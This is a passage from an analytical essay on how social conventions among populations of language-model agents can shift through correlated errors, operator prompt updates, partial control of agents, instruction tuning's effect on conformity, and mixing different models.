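The earlier models of how conventions change mostly assume that agents deviate independently. In the example with 24 agents where eight have to switch together, independent mistakes at a rate of 1 percent produce eight at once about once in 16 billion rounds. But copies of a language model can make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose that nobody errs in 999 rounds out of 1,000, but in the remaining round something in their shared prompt makes each agent switch with probability one half. Each agent then errs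 only 0.05 percent of the time, a twentieth as often as before, yet at least eight switch together about once in 1,000 rounds. An observer who counted only one agent's mistakes would badly overestimate how safe the convention was.

A small change to a shared prompt can change the behaviour of all the copies of a model at once. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, presenting the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence took Phi-3 from forming conventions in 90 percent of runs to forming none. Giving Llama 3.1 agents a self-interested persona took them from never forming a convention to always forming one. These experiments changed how populations started, so they don't show that the same edit would break an established convention.

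An operator who updates every copy switches the whole population with one decision. This is more like the Swedish government moving all traffic to the right in 1967 than one driver changing sides. It is also easier, because the operator doesn't have to persuade the copies that the others will switch. An operator who controls the agents' histories can also replace the precedents, as Leibo and colleagues' editor does. If the operator changes only the instructions, the copies may still have memories that favour the old practice.

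An operator who runs only some of the agents faces a coordination problem with everybody else. The contract payoffs are again 2, 1 and 0, in a large population that mixes at random. If an operator runs a share *s* of the agents and switches them all, each earns 2*s* on average, compared with 1 before. The operator gains immediately if *s* is above one half, even if nobody follows. With 40 percent of the agents, the operator's copies earn only 0.8, but outsiders earn 0.6 and would earn 0.8 by switching too. With 20 percent, the copies earn 0.4 and outsiders have no reason to follow, so the operator is in much the same position as a lone deviator, despite running thousands of agents.

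Retraining can also change how readily copies follow others. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and others in which models often gave up a correct answer when several simulated participants all gave the same wrong one. Instruction tuning reduced this sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. A committed minority that was large enough to change a convention before retraining might therefore fail afterward.

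### Mixed populations

Populations of different models should depend more on precedent, because their members start with less in common. By Ballestero and colleagues' averages, two agents drawn from an equal mix of ten models would pick the same answer about 38 percent of the time without an incentive to match, compared with 58 percent for copies of one model and 14 percent for people. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so mixing them doesn't remove shared preferences.

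Where agents' preferences conflict, the history of their interactions may decide the outcome. A population split evenly between QwQ-32B agents, which drift towards "her" among themselves, and GPT-4o agents, which drift towards "his", would have no shared preference. Repeated runs might then end on different words, which would be better evidence of precedent than runs with copies of one model that share a preference. One model might also respond more strongly to mismatches than the other and so switch first.

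An operator's update to one model would switch only that model's share of a mixed population. Mixing also makes coordination on first encounters less reliable. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed more than models from different ones. A prompt that asked for the option most culturally relevant to people raised agreement in their mixed group to at least the human level. But all the operators would have to use it, and an operator who adopted it alone could leave its agents choosing differently from everyone else's.
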